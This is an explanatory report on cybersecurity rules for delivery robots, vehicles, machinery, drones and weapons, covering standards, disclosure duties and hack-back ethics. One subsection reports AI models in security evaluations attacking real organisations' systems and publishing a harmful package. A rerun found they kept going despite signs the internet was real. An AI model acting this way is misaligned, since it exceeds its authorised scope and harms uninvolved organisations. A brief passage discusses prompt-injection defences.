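The best-known prescriptive rule comes from ETSI EN 303 645, a 2020 standard for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. It requires any password on such a device to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. This rules out universal defaults such as "admin", which attackers have used to take over large numbers of devices at once. The maker of a commercial delivery robot could adopt the same rule, even though the robot isn't a consumer device, and an assessor could check compliance in an afternoon.

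A prescriptive rule covers only what it specifies. A rule about passwords wouldn't have prohibited the built-in keys that Unitree robots shared, because a key isn't a password. ETSI covers keys in a separate provision, which requires the secrets that protect updates and communications to be unique to each device. Stopping the G1 from accepting Bluetooth messages that needed no secret would have taken another rule, about authentication. Each kind of failure needs its own rule, which is usually written only after somebody has suffered that failure.

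The delivery company would do best to use prescriptive rules against known mistakes that are never justified, such as shared passwords and unsigned updates. It could then use outcome tests for functions that can hurt people, and a review process to catch what the rules and tests miss.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague to enforce

Critics of laws like Article 15(5) object that words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" are too vague to guide companies or for regulators to enforce. A company can't be sure that it complies, and may find out that it doesn't only when an authority objects. The authority then has to win an argument about engineering. Honest companies may also reach different answers, as in the tyre-pressure example.

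The European Commission's request defines "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. It doesn't necessarily include the latest research. Under this definition, a company probably has to sign its updates, as carmakers and phone makers have done for years. It is less clear whether the company must also separate the planner from untrusted text, as the CaMeL design did in 2025. An assessor could check official guidance and how many comparable products separate the two.

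This definition is a problem where good practice is still weak. With prompt injection, for example, a company could match its best competitors and still have a planner that strangers can control. Article 15(5) requires resilience as well as appropriate technical solutions. The sensible reading is that such a company must reduce what the planner can do, for instance by taking away its authority over the lid.

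The GDPR also requires "appropriate" security, and regulators have enforced that duty. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million after attackers stole the data of more than 400,000 customers. The regulator listed ordinary measures the airline could have taken, such as limiting access to its systems and requiring more than a password for employee accounts. But the fine came two years after the attack. Regulators can use a vague duty to punish a company whose robot has already hurt someone, but the duty is less useful to an engineer deciding which chip to buy.

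Defenders of broad wording reply that fixed lists become outdated. A list from 2020 might well have required elliptic-curve signatures for software updates, but AI companies' discoveries have since cast doubt on those signatures. A company that followed the old list would comply with the law but might be unable to secure its robot. Changing a statute can take years, and during that time every maker has a legal reason to keep the old method.

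This is a good argument for broad words in a statute, but a weaker one for repeating them in a standard, which a committee can revise without going back to parliament. Some fixed rules also last because they don't name a technology. The ban on universal default passwords is as sound in 2026 as it was in 2020, whereas a rule requiring eight characters would now be outdated. A standard can therefore set exact minimum requirements, give each a review date, and use "appropriate" only for what a company must do beyond them. If the final version of prEN 18282 lets providers set every pass mark, the critics will have a strong case.

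### Who writes the pass marks

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, sets these limits. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't see who was taking part. The committee doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or membership, and people have to pay to read its drafts. Germany's standards body, for example, sells the CEN/CENELEC cybersecurity draft from €149.80.

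In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which found that more than half of the experts were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent. The Commission added that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and companies are the standards' main users. The survey is limited evidence of balance, because a headcount doesn't show who drafts the text, and an independent expert may have industry clients. Outsiders can't check either point, since the Commission itself has no list of the experts' affiliations.

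The law on how much of EU standard-setting must be public is partly unsettled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard has been cited, and that releasing working papers earlier would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

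The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made several suggestions for more openness. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) made her suggestions public. The Commission can decline to follow them. A change in the law would go further, and lawmakers have an opportunity to make one because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standards, as Adach (2026) notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

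Security is a weak reason to keep the drafts of a security standard secret, because attackers will be able to read the final text anyway. If a robot maker proposed a limit of 1 failure in 100 and a consumer group proposed 1 in 10,000, the public would have good reason to know who proposed each figure and why the committee chose the one it did.

### Voluntary standards in the United States

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. No legal duty equivalent to Article 15(5) backs the initiative. A delivery company can therefore ignore the resulting guidance without breaking the law, and it gets no presumption of conformity if it follows the guidance.

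Voluntary guidance can still have legal and financial consequences. A customer can require it in a contract, and an insurer can ask whether a company follows it before setting a premium. If a company advertises that it follows a NIST standard and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive. An assessor can check the same things under a contract as under a law, such as whether each agent has its own credentials and how soon they expire.

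The American approach is faster than the European one. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices for control incidents in October 2026, within months of that summer's incidents, while CEN and CENELEC have been working on AI Act standards since the Commission's first request in 2023. The European route takes longer partly because the standards affect what companies may sell. The American practices are easier to ignore, particularly for a small maker whose customers never ask about security.

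### IEEE's ethical standards

The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, sets out eight ethical principles for autonomous and intelligent systems. The principle on awareness of misuse requires their creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of the systems in operation. Nobody could meet that requirement literally, and no assessor could test it. The principle is still useful because it covers people with authorised access, whom Article 15(5) leaves out. A team that considered only intruders would miss a customer who uses a valid account to send a robot to an ex-partner's door every evening, or an employee with proper access who browses the video.

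The IEEE 7000 series of standards helps engineers put some of these principles into practice. Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, a design team consults the people a system will affect, identifies and ranks their values, and derives requirements traceable to those values. Other standards in the series are more specific. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, so an assessor can score a robot separately for each group. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, including safe stops.

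Residents might tell the delivery robot's team that they don't want machines listening to them. The team could rank their privacy above the company's wish to analyse street noise, and derive the requirement that the robot has no microphone. An assessor could then check the consultation records, the reasoning and the robot itself. But IEEE 7000 is a process standard and doesn't specify which value should take priority. Another company could consult the same residents, rank crime prevention above privacy, and fit microphones to its robots while following the standard just as carefully.

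## Binding rules for vehicles, machinery, drones and weapons

A company can sell a delivery robot without following IEEE 7000, but a carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU until an authority has examined how the model resists cyberattacks. The rules depend on a machine's legal category, so the makers of cars, tractors and drones can have different security duties even when their machines run similar software.

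### The two approvals a carmaker needs

UN Regulation 155 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that contain at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that manages parts such as brakes or door locks. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted it in 2020. Countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) divides the approval process into an audit of the company and an approval of each model.

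In the audit, an authority examines the maker's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding risks, testing defences, supervising suppliers and responding to attacks. A maker that passes gets a certificate that lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it at any time. The processes must cover a model until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road, so the maker must keep watching for attacks after production ends.

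To get a vehicle model approved, the maker assesses its risks, usually with the ISO/SAE 21434 method, then adds defences and tests them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated high. An attack the maker wrongly scored as difficult may therefore get less attention from the authority too. After approval, the maker has to report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

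An annex lists threats that every maker must consider, with defences for many of them.

| Where the threat arises | An example in the annex |
|---|---|
| Servers behind the vehicles | An employee abuses their access |
| Communication channels | An attacker replays an old message to install older software |
| Updates | A thief steals the software provider's signing keys |
| People's mistakes | Someone tricks an owner into loading malicious software |
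| External connections | An infected device is plugged into a USB port |
| Data and code in the vehicle | An attacker extracts cryptographic keys |
| Weak design | The vehicle uses an algorithm that will soon be obsolete |

The last example matters more now than it did in 2020, given the AI companies' recent findings about cryptography. The annex doesn't specifically mention poisoned training data or stickers on road signs. Makers must still consider "any other relevant risk", but an authority can more easily refuse approval over a listed threat. In September 2026, the UN working group on vehicle cybersecurity invited its members to consider a general update of the annex.

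UN Regulation 156 applies a similar scheme to software updates. The maker needs a certified update process and must work out whether each update changes anything an authority has approved, such as braking. If it does, the maker may need to have the approval extended first. The vehicle must check that the update is genuine, and return to the previous version or a safe state if the installation fails.

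However, the maker itself verifies what an update contains. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, concludes that existing rules therefore don't adequately cover deliberately malicious updates.

### Withdrawn models and the record of attacks

Regulation 155 began applying to new models in the EU in July 2022. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, it has applied to all new vehicles there since 7 July 2024 and to new models in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

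Some carmakers dropped older models instead of redesigning their electronics. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU, though it still sold the Macan elsewhere. Volkswagen had already ended production of its small Up, partly for the same reason. The regulation was less strict for models first approved before July 2024. If a maker could show that it couldn't have developed such a model under a certified system, it only had to show that it had adequately considered security. Even so, the companies evidently decided that the work wasn't worthwhile for models near the end of production.

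The withdrawals show that the regulation affects what companies sell, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced attacks. Upstream, which sells vehicle security, counted 409 publicly reported incidents in 2024, up from 295 in 2023. Those figures include attacks on charging stations and company servers, and depend on what victims and researchers disclose. It is also too early to expect a large effect. The EU has roughly 250 million cars and registers 10 to 11 million new ones a year, so only about one car in ten was first registered after July 2024.

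### Tests without a pass mark

Regulation 155 requires makers to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing", but it doesn't specify how long testers should spend, how skilled they should be or what result counts as a pass. During the drafting in 2019, the European Commission's expert wanted pass/fail criteria, even for audits, because countries would have to accept each other's approvals, according to a session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

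The regulation instead leaves the methods to national authorities. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, wrote its own procedures for auditing makers and testing vehicles. A maker could apply to the least demanding authority and then sell the model in every country that recognises the approval. To limit this, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a secure database before it approves its first vehicle. Other authorities have 14 days to comment, but the public can't see how strict the tests were.

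A maker can also get its management certificate in one country and its model approval in another, so the second authority may know little about how the company handles attacks. Germany has proposed requiring the same authority to issue both. Associations of carmakers and suppliers object that authorities would then have to approve the same management system several times. They would rather let the second authority ask for more information and refuse approval if it doesn't get enough. The working group discussed the question in September without reaching agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Both changes would help the authority approving the model judge the company, but the tests would still have no pass mark.

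### The regulation on automated driving

WP.29 voted in June 2026 for two sets of rules on self-driving cars. One is a global technical regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt in their own laws. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which is binding and meant for countries that use type approval. The binding regulation is taking longer to come into effect than the period of about a month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before about 30 January 2027.

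Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this mainly with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. They must also monitor their cars after sale and report serious safety events.

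The security provisions are less developed. The rules require cybersecurity and software update capabilities, and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security vendor's blog post, describes them as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The UN's cybersecurity group still had a review of these provisions on its September agenda. Britain has proposed additions to Regulation 155 on remote operation, but the group didn't get to them at that meeting.

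Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would broaden what manufacturers have to report. An earlier version covered attacks that had compromised a safety-relevant control unit, while the new proposal covers any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. Authorities would then learn of some flaws before anyone exploited them, but would also have many more reports to read.

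### China's listed tests and America's recalls

China's mandatory standard GB 44495 has applied to new models of car, lorry and bus since 1 January 2026, and will apply to previously approved models from January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a security management system. It also sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, updates and data, each with a test procedure, so two laboratories testing the same car should perform much the same checks.

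For example, systems with external connections must not contain a serious flaw that has been public in a recognised vulnerability database for more than six months and that the maker has not dealt with. Testers can check this with a list and a scanning tool. But a car with a serious flaw published five months ago could pass, even though attackers using AI may need only days to exploit it. Another rule prohibits the car from sending data directly abroad, except through some user actions, such as visiting a foreign website. Testers can check this by recording the car's network traffic and looking for foreign addresses.

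Chinese makers can prepare for known tests, while European makers must persuade an authority that their own tests were good enough. The Chinese method catches known mistakes more consistently. Regulation 155 gives an authority more freedom to examine an unusual design, but that helps only if the authority has skilled staff and uses them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national rules on automated driving would likewise build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

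The United States has no equivalent approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, none of which sets general cybersecurity requirements. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2022. It can also require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, as a remotely exploitable flaw might. The 2015 Jeep recall covered a very large number of cars, but Fiat Chrysler began it only after the researchers' demonstration.

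The UN vote doesn't change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published while the global regulation was still a draft, explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it. If a country decides it can't, it has to give its reasons in writing.

### Machinery and tractors

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory robots, lifts and many other machines, and replaces a directive from 2006 that had no specific requirement on hacking. The new requirement, called "protection against corruption", covers both accidental and intentional changes. A maker has to do the following:

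1. Make sure that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, can't create a hazardous situation.
2. Identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately.
3. Enable the machine to show which safety software is installed.
4. Make the machine record evidence of any change to that software, whether the change was legitimate or not.

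A separate requirement on control systems covers "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Records of new versions of safety software must be available for five years. This is longer than the one year suggested earlier for the delivery robot's command logs, but its software version records would contain almost no personal data.

These duties concern physical danger. They clearly cover a forged command that sends the robot into traffic, but unauthorized copying of its video creates no such danger. The duties do not define "adequately", but European standards bodies have been preparing a standard, EN 50742, to specify suitable protection.

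The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act ended its overlap with these rules. Makers no longer need a second set of documents, but the Machinery Regulation as adopted doesn't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples, which the AI Act names. An authority would have to argue that such attacks are "reasonably foreseeable", which shouldn't be difficult because so many researchers have published them.

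Tractors have their own EU approval law and fall outside both Regulation 155 and the main machinery rules. ISO has been drafting a cybersecurity standard for agricultural machinery, ISO 24882, to fill part of this gap, but following it will be voluntary by default. Farm machines need such a standard because many already accept remote commands. In 2022, the manufacturer of farm vehicles stolen from Ukraine during the war disabled them remotely. An intruder with the same access could disable a region's tractors at harvest time.

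### Drones and foreign suppliers

EU aviation rules divide drone flights by risk. Operators that need an authorisation, as most delivery services do, must take measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access. Class C2 drones, which weigh less than 4 kilograms and may fly fairly close to people, need a control link protected against unauthorised access. A drone that obeyed unsigned commands from anyone, as the first version of MAVLink allowed, wouldn't meet that requirement. Since February 2026, companies that provide traffic services for drones have also had to run an information security management system and report incidents.

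The United States has focused more on where drones come from. A law passed in December 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones made by companies with specified links to China and certain other countries. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new drone models and critical components made in any foreign country, though it has since made exceptions. People can still fly foreign models that the FCC approved earlier.

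A January 2025 Commerce Department rule similarly bars companies from selling passenger cars in the United States with certain connectivity or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on connectivity hardware start with model year 2030.

### The argument over country of origin

Supporters of these bans argue that no test can remove the risk from a supplier that can change a product after sale. A car could pass a laboratory's tests, and the maker could then send it a harmful update with a valid signature. Encryption and secure boot wouldn't stop the update, because the maker holds the keys. A government with power over the maker could order it to send such an update.

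The NIS Cooperation Group accepts this argument. Of the 107 risks it examined, 14 reached its highest combined rating, and two of these involve a hostile government pressuring a carmaker or a major supplier. The group considers such an attack unlikely but potentially devastating. The tractor case shows that manufacturers can disable vehicles remotely. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, found an undisclosed function in a bus that let the manufacturer stop it remotely. Neither case involved a government ordering a company to harm its customers.

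Critics reply that a product's origin is a poor guide to its flaws. Researchers have taken control of Unitree's Chinese robots, but also of an American Jeep, and of Kias and Subarus through those companies' own websites. A ban on Chinese robots would not stop a domestically made robot from accepting Bluetooth commands from strangers. A ban on finished products can also miss foreign components in domestic products.

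This reply is correct about accidental flaws, but it doesn't address coercion. A flawless product is still dangerous if its maker intends harm and can update it. A stronger objection is that governments could limit the maker's access without banning the product. For example, they could require each update to have a second signature from an independent body in the buyer's country that had examined the software, so the maker could no longer change the fleet alone. But the reviewers might miss a hidden backdoor, particularly in an AI model, and would delay urgent repairs.

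The case for a ban is therefore strongest for components that receive remote updates and can control movement or communications. The NIS Cooperation Group wants to protect these components first. The case is weak for a motor with no software. The FCC's restriction on drones from every foreign country is also broader than this argument supports, because the risk of coercion depends on which government has power over the supplier. Suppliers that a government allows still need to pass the ordinary security tests.

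### Weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is an internal order, so it binds the department's staff but gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

The directive's definition of weapon failure includes failures caused by enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing, as well as by coding errors and human mistakes. Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to what could happen if an unauthorised person interfered with the weapon. They must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who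 adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which is more demanding than testing it against a fixed list of known attacks.

The directive also prohibits semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, from selecting new targets themselves if the communications link fails. Otherwise, an enemy could jam the link and cause the weapon to choose targets without supervision.

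Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive doesn't specify how often a weapon may fail. Outsiders generally can't see the test results, so they can judge whether the requirements are sensible but not how well a particular weapon meets them.

### Which rules bind the delivery robot

Regulation 155 doesn't apply to the delivery robot in the EU, because the robot travels at about 5 kilometres an hour and has no seat. EU approval law for cars and lorries covers motor vehicles designed to exceed 25 kilometres an hour, and the law for motorcycles and similar vehicles excludes anything without a seat. In China, GB 44495 doesn't cover the robot either. In the United States, NHTSA's recall powers and the Commerce Department rule probably don't cover it, because they concern vehicles made primarily for public streets, roads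 and highways, and the robot is built for pavements.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car security rules | Don't apply | Probably don't apply | Don't apply |
| Rules for the robot and its maker | Radio equipment rules since August 2025; Machinery Regulation from January 2027; most of the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | FCC approval of its radios; state laws on connected devices | A duty to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days |
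| Rules for the company that runs it | GDPR | State and city robot rules; the FTC's powers over unfair or deceptive practices | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |

EU radio equipment rules already require internet-connected devices to avoid harming networks and to protect any personal data they handle. From January 2027, the maker of a new robot will also have to show that outsiders can't create a hazard by connecting to it. The open Bluetooth set-up on Unitree's G1 would be hard to justify under that rule.

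The same robot could probably go on sale in much of the United States. Many state laws on delivery robots limit weight and speed and require brakes or insurance, but they contain little about hacking. California requires makers of connected devices sold there to include reasonable security features, which for some devices means a unique password. That law may not cover a company that uses the robots it builds instead of selling them. The FTC could still act if the company misled customers about security or protected their data poorly.

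China's two-day reporting rule applies to makers of network products in general, so it covers the robot even though the car standard doesn't. Under the rule, makers must report flaws to the government quickly, but a robot doesn't have to pass a security test before sale.

A company that wants one design for all three markets should start with the EU's requirements, which are the most detailed about the robot itself, and then check China's limits on sending data abroad. It may also eventually face an approval system like the one for cars. UN expert groups have concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

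## Legal and ethical limits on security measures

Approval and product rules require makers to keep attackers out, but other laws limit what anyone may do in the name of security. A researcher who probes a stranger's robot or a company that disables an attacker's computer may be committing a crime, even if doing so makes people safer.

### Testing a machine, with or without permission

Suppose a researcher buys one of the delivery company's retired robots at auction and wants to examine its software. US copyright law prohibits bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the robot's software, even if the researcher owns the robot. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired or whose owner has agreed to the test. The current version lasts until October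 2027. It doesn't allow researchers to distribute tools for breaking the lock, and it doesn't excuse a breach of any other law.

Those other laws matter as soon as the robot connects to the fleet server, which still belongs to the company. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith research that avoids harm, but the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, as passed, has no defence for researchers, though a minister said in December 2025 that the government wanted to add one. Portugal changed its law that month so that researchers can avoid punishment for uninvited testing if they meet several conditions, such as reporting the flaw promptly, disrupting nothing and taking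 no more data than they need to prove the flaw exists.

The main argument for protecting researchers who test systems without permission is that they have found flaws in Unitree's robots, Shark's vacuums and Kia's dealer system, and criminals will look for such flaws anyway. But an outsider can't know what a test will break, and a robot that freezes during one may be halfway across a road. A criminal caught breaking into a server could also claim to be a researcher. Conditions like Portugal's address much of this, because a court can check whether someone reported the flaw and how much they copied. These conditions work less well for machines that move, because even a careful test can hurt somebody. Researchers should do those tests on robots they own, away from public roads.

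Many companies publish a safe-harbour promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. The promise covers only the company's own systems and lawsuits. It doesn't prevent prosecutors from bringing charges, and it doesn't count as consent from customers whose recordings a researcher might see.

### When an AI model attacks the wrong target

In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. In August Anthropic found a fourth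 incident, dating from January.

Nobody at those organisations had consented. A human penetration tester normally works from a signed document that lists the systems they may attack. According to Anthropic, none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The model hadn't selected those systems, so a list of permitted targets would have protected them only if the model had also treated publishing the package as forbidden.

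Responsibility is harder to assign. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that assessment in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real and the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless.

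This finding matters for making better models but probably matters less in court. A model can't stand trial, and nothing suggests that an employee meant to enter the victims' systems, so a charge of intentional access would be difficult to prove. A victim would have a better chance with a claim of negligence, which depends on what the companies did. They ran models without the usual safeguards against hacking, didn't check that the test network was sealed, and didn't read the records in time. Anthropic can fairly reply that testers have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, but removing them is also a reason to check the network more carefully. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

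Not all tests are designed to use a sealed network, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately connected it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and contacted the victims on 27 July. The delay before the review was much longer, since the earliest of the three dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. The victims of the January incident waited at least six months. European law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, but that period starts only when the organisation knows about the breach. When a test goes wrong and causes the breach, the tester may be the only one who knows.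 Live monitoring of tests is therefore part of the duty to give notice. Anthropic has since told all the affected parties and has agreed to an investigation by METR, with access to staff and transcripts.

### Coordinated disclosure and the European deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, and they agree on a date when both will publish. The wait keeps the flaw from attackers while the maker prepares a fix. To pressure slow makers, many researchers set a limit, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix is ready.

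Much of this used to be voluntary for makers, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made part of it a legal duty (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Makers of connected products have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting).

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
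|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | The same |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | The same |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month |

The reports go to a national response team and, in most cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. Makers don't have to report a flaw that they patched before anyone exploited it, according to TechTarget. A researcher's private warning about the delivery robot's Bluetooth link would therefore not start the reporting period, but evidence that a thief had used the flaw would. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, and a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. Makers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, and they have some reason not to,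 since they would have to report any they found.

The strongest practical objection is that many of the reports will describe flaws that have no fix yet. For this reason, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the collection an extraordinary target. The Commission has allowed the national team that receives a report to delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases. This reduces the number of copies, but the first team still holds one. A maker can limit the danger by keeping the early warning short, since authorities need to know which product is under attack before they need to know how the attack works.

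### The PHP flaws and the ninety-day wait

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites, tested how well secrecy works when researchers use AI. An attacker could use them to run programs on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. The security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix without side effects and repeatedly put the work aside. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying fault, and a third company, Wiz, reported it on 24 August.

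The repair became the team's top priority and took 71 days, less than the usual 90. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the flaws stayed secret until 20 October, shortly before the planned release, when someone posted their reference numbers on a public forum. PHP brought its release forward by a day. The reference numbers contain no technical details, but by then a hint was enough to find the flaws. Moussouris (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that a researcher's remark about a coming PHP bug led the software supplier Chainguard to look for it with an AI model, and its team found the flaws the same night.

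PHP had given the fix to distributors, including Chainguard, in confidence. On 21 October, Chainguard shipped it to its own customers more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that the wait should end once attacks begin. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit, and that Chainguard had broken the agreement alone. A day later, Amazon reported attempted attacks going back to 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). That gives Lorenc's argument some support, although experts had seen no attempt succeed. But an early fix shows attackers what to look for while everyone else is still unprotected. The people who bear that risk should have a say, so the parties to the agreement should decide in advance what evidence ends the wait and who judges it.

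A secret also gets harder to keep as more organisations share it. If each of 20 organisations independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With five organisations it is about 10%. AI increases the number of organisations that share the secret, because it helps more of them find the flaw and each new finder has to join the agreement.

Publishing a fix can prompt attackers to exploit the flaw before users install it. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a WordPress flaw that attackers were using about an hour and a half after its fix came out in July. The PHP flaws proved harder to exploit. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline as a precaution, while officials in three countries saw no successful break-ins. A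 week later, one security firm had counted six successful break-ins, and another reported a breach of servers linked to the US government (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026).

The fix was also incomplete. A further flaw became public two days after the October release, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that its repair was not due until November. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November release fixed seven critical flaws, including one left over from the October repair. A much shorter deadline might have produced more such mistakes.

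A fixed period is still useful as a maximum. Without one, the PHP team had left the problem unresolved since 2024. But a fixed period is a poor guide to how long a flaw will stay secret, so makers should prepare to publish on any day of the wait, as PHP had reserved the right to do if details leaked or attacks began. The robot's maker has an advantage over PHP because it can update its whole fleet before publishing anything. If the update takes three days to reach every robot, however, anyone who copies it from the first robot has three days to study it, so the riskiest robots should get it first or stay in the depot until updated.

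### Striking back at an attacker

Suppose an attacker is sending forged commands to the delivery fleet and the company can see which computer they come from. Some people argue that the company should be allowed to break into that computer and disable it. The argument runs like this:

1. The attack is doing serious harm now.
2. The police can't stop it in time.
3. The company knows which machine is responsible.
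4. Disabling that machine would stop the attack.
5. The strike would harm nobody else, or very few people compared with the attack.
6. A person may use necessary and proportionate force against an attacker, and the same should hold for computers.

The claim about the police is often true, particularly when the attacker is abroad. But it is hard to identify the attacker's machine, because attackers commonly work through computers they have already hijacked. The commands may come from a hospital's server or a stranger's vacuum cleaner. If the company struck 40 times a month and identified the right machine 95% of the time, it would hit two wrong ones each month. Even the right machine may belong to another victim. Disabling it could do serious damage, for instance if it were another company's robot crossing a road, and the attacker could switch to a different machine within minutes.

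Physical self-defence is easier to justify than a strike on someone else's machine because the defender can usually see the attacker and judge the result. The comparison with self-defence therefore supports a strike only in unusual cases, when the company has strong evidence about the machine, knows what else depends on it and has no gentler option. Usually the company can instead block the traffic, replace its keys or disconnect its own server. It may also shut down its own hijacked robots, since it needs nobody's permission to enter machines it owns.

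The law restricts striking back at attackers more tightly than ethics does. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defence, and a bill to create a limited one, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, never passed. A strike on a machine abroad may also break that country's law. Governments have more authority to act. In 2021 the FBI got court permission to remove attackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets its police and armed forces neutralise servers used in attacks. Officials can misidentify a machine too, but a court or an oversight body can examine their evidence beforehand, and the victim of a mistake knows whom to hold responsible.

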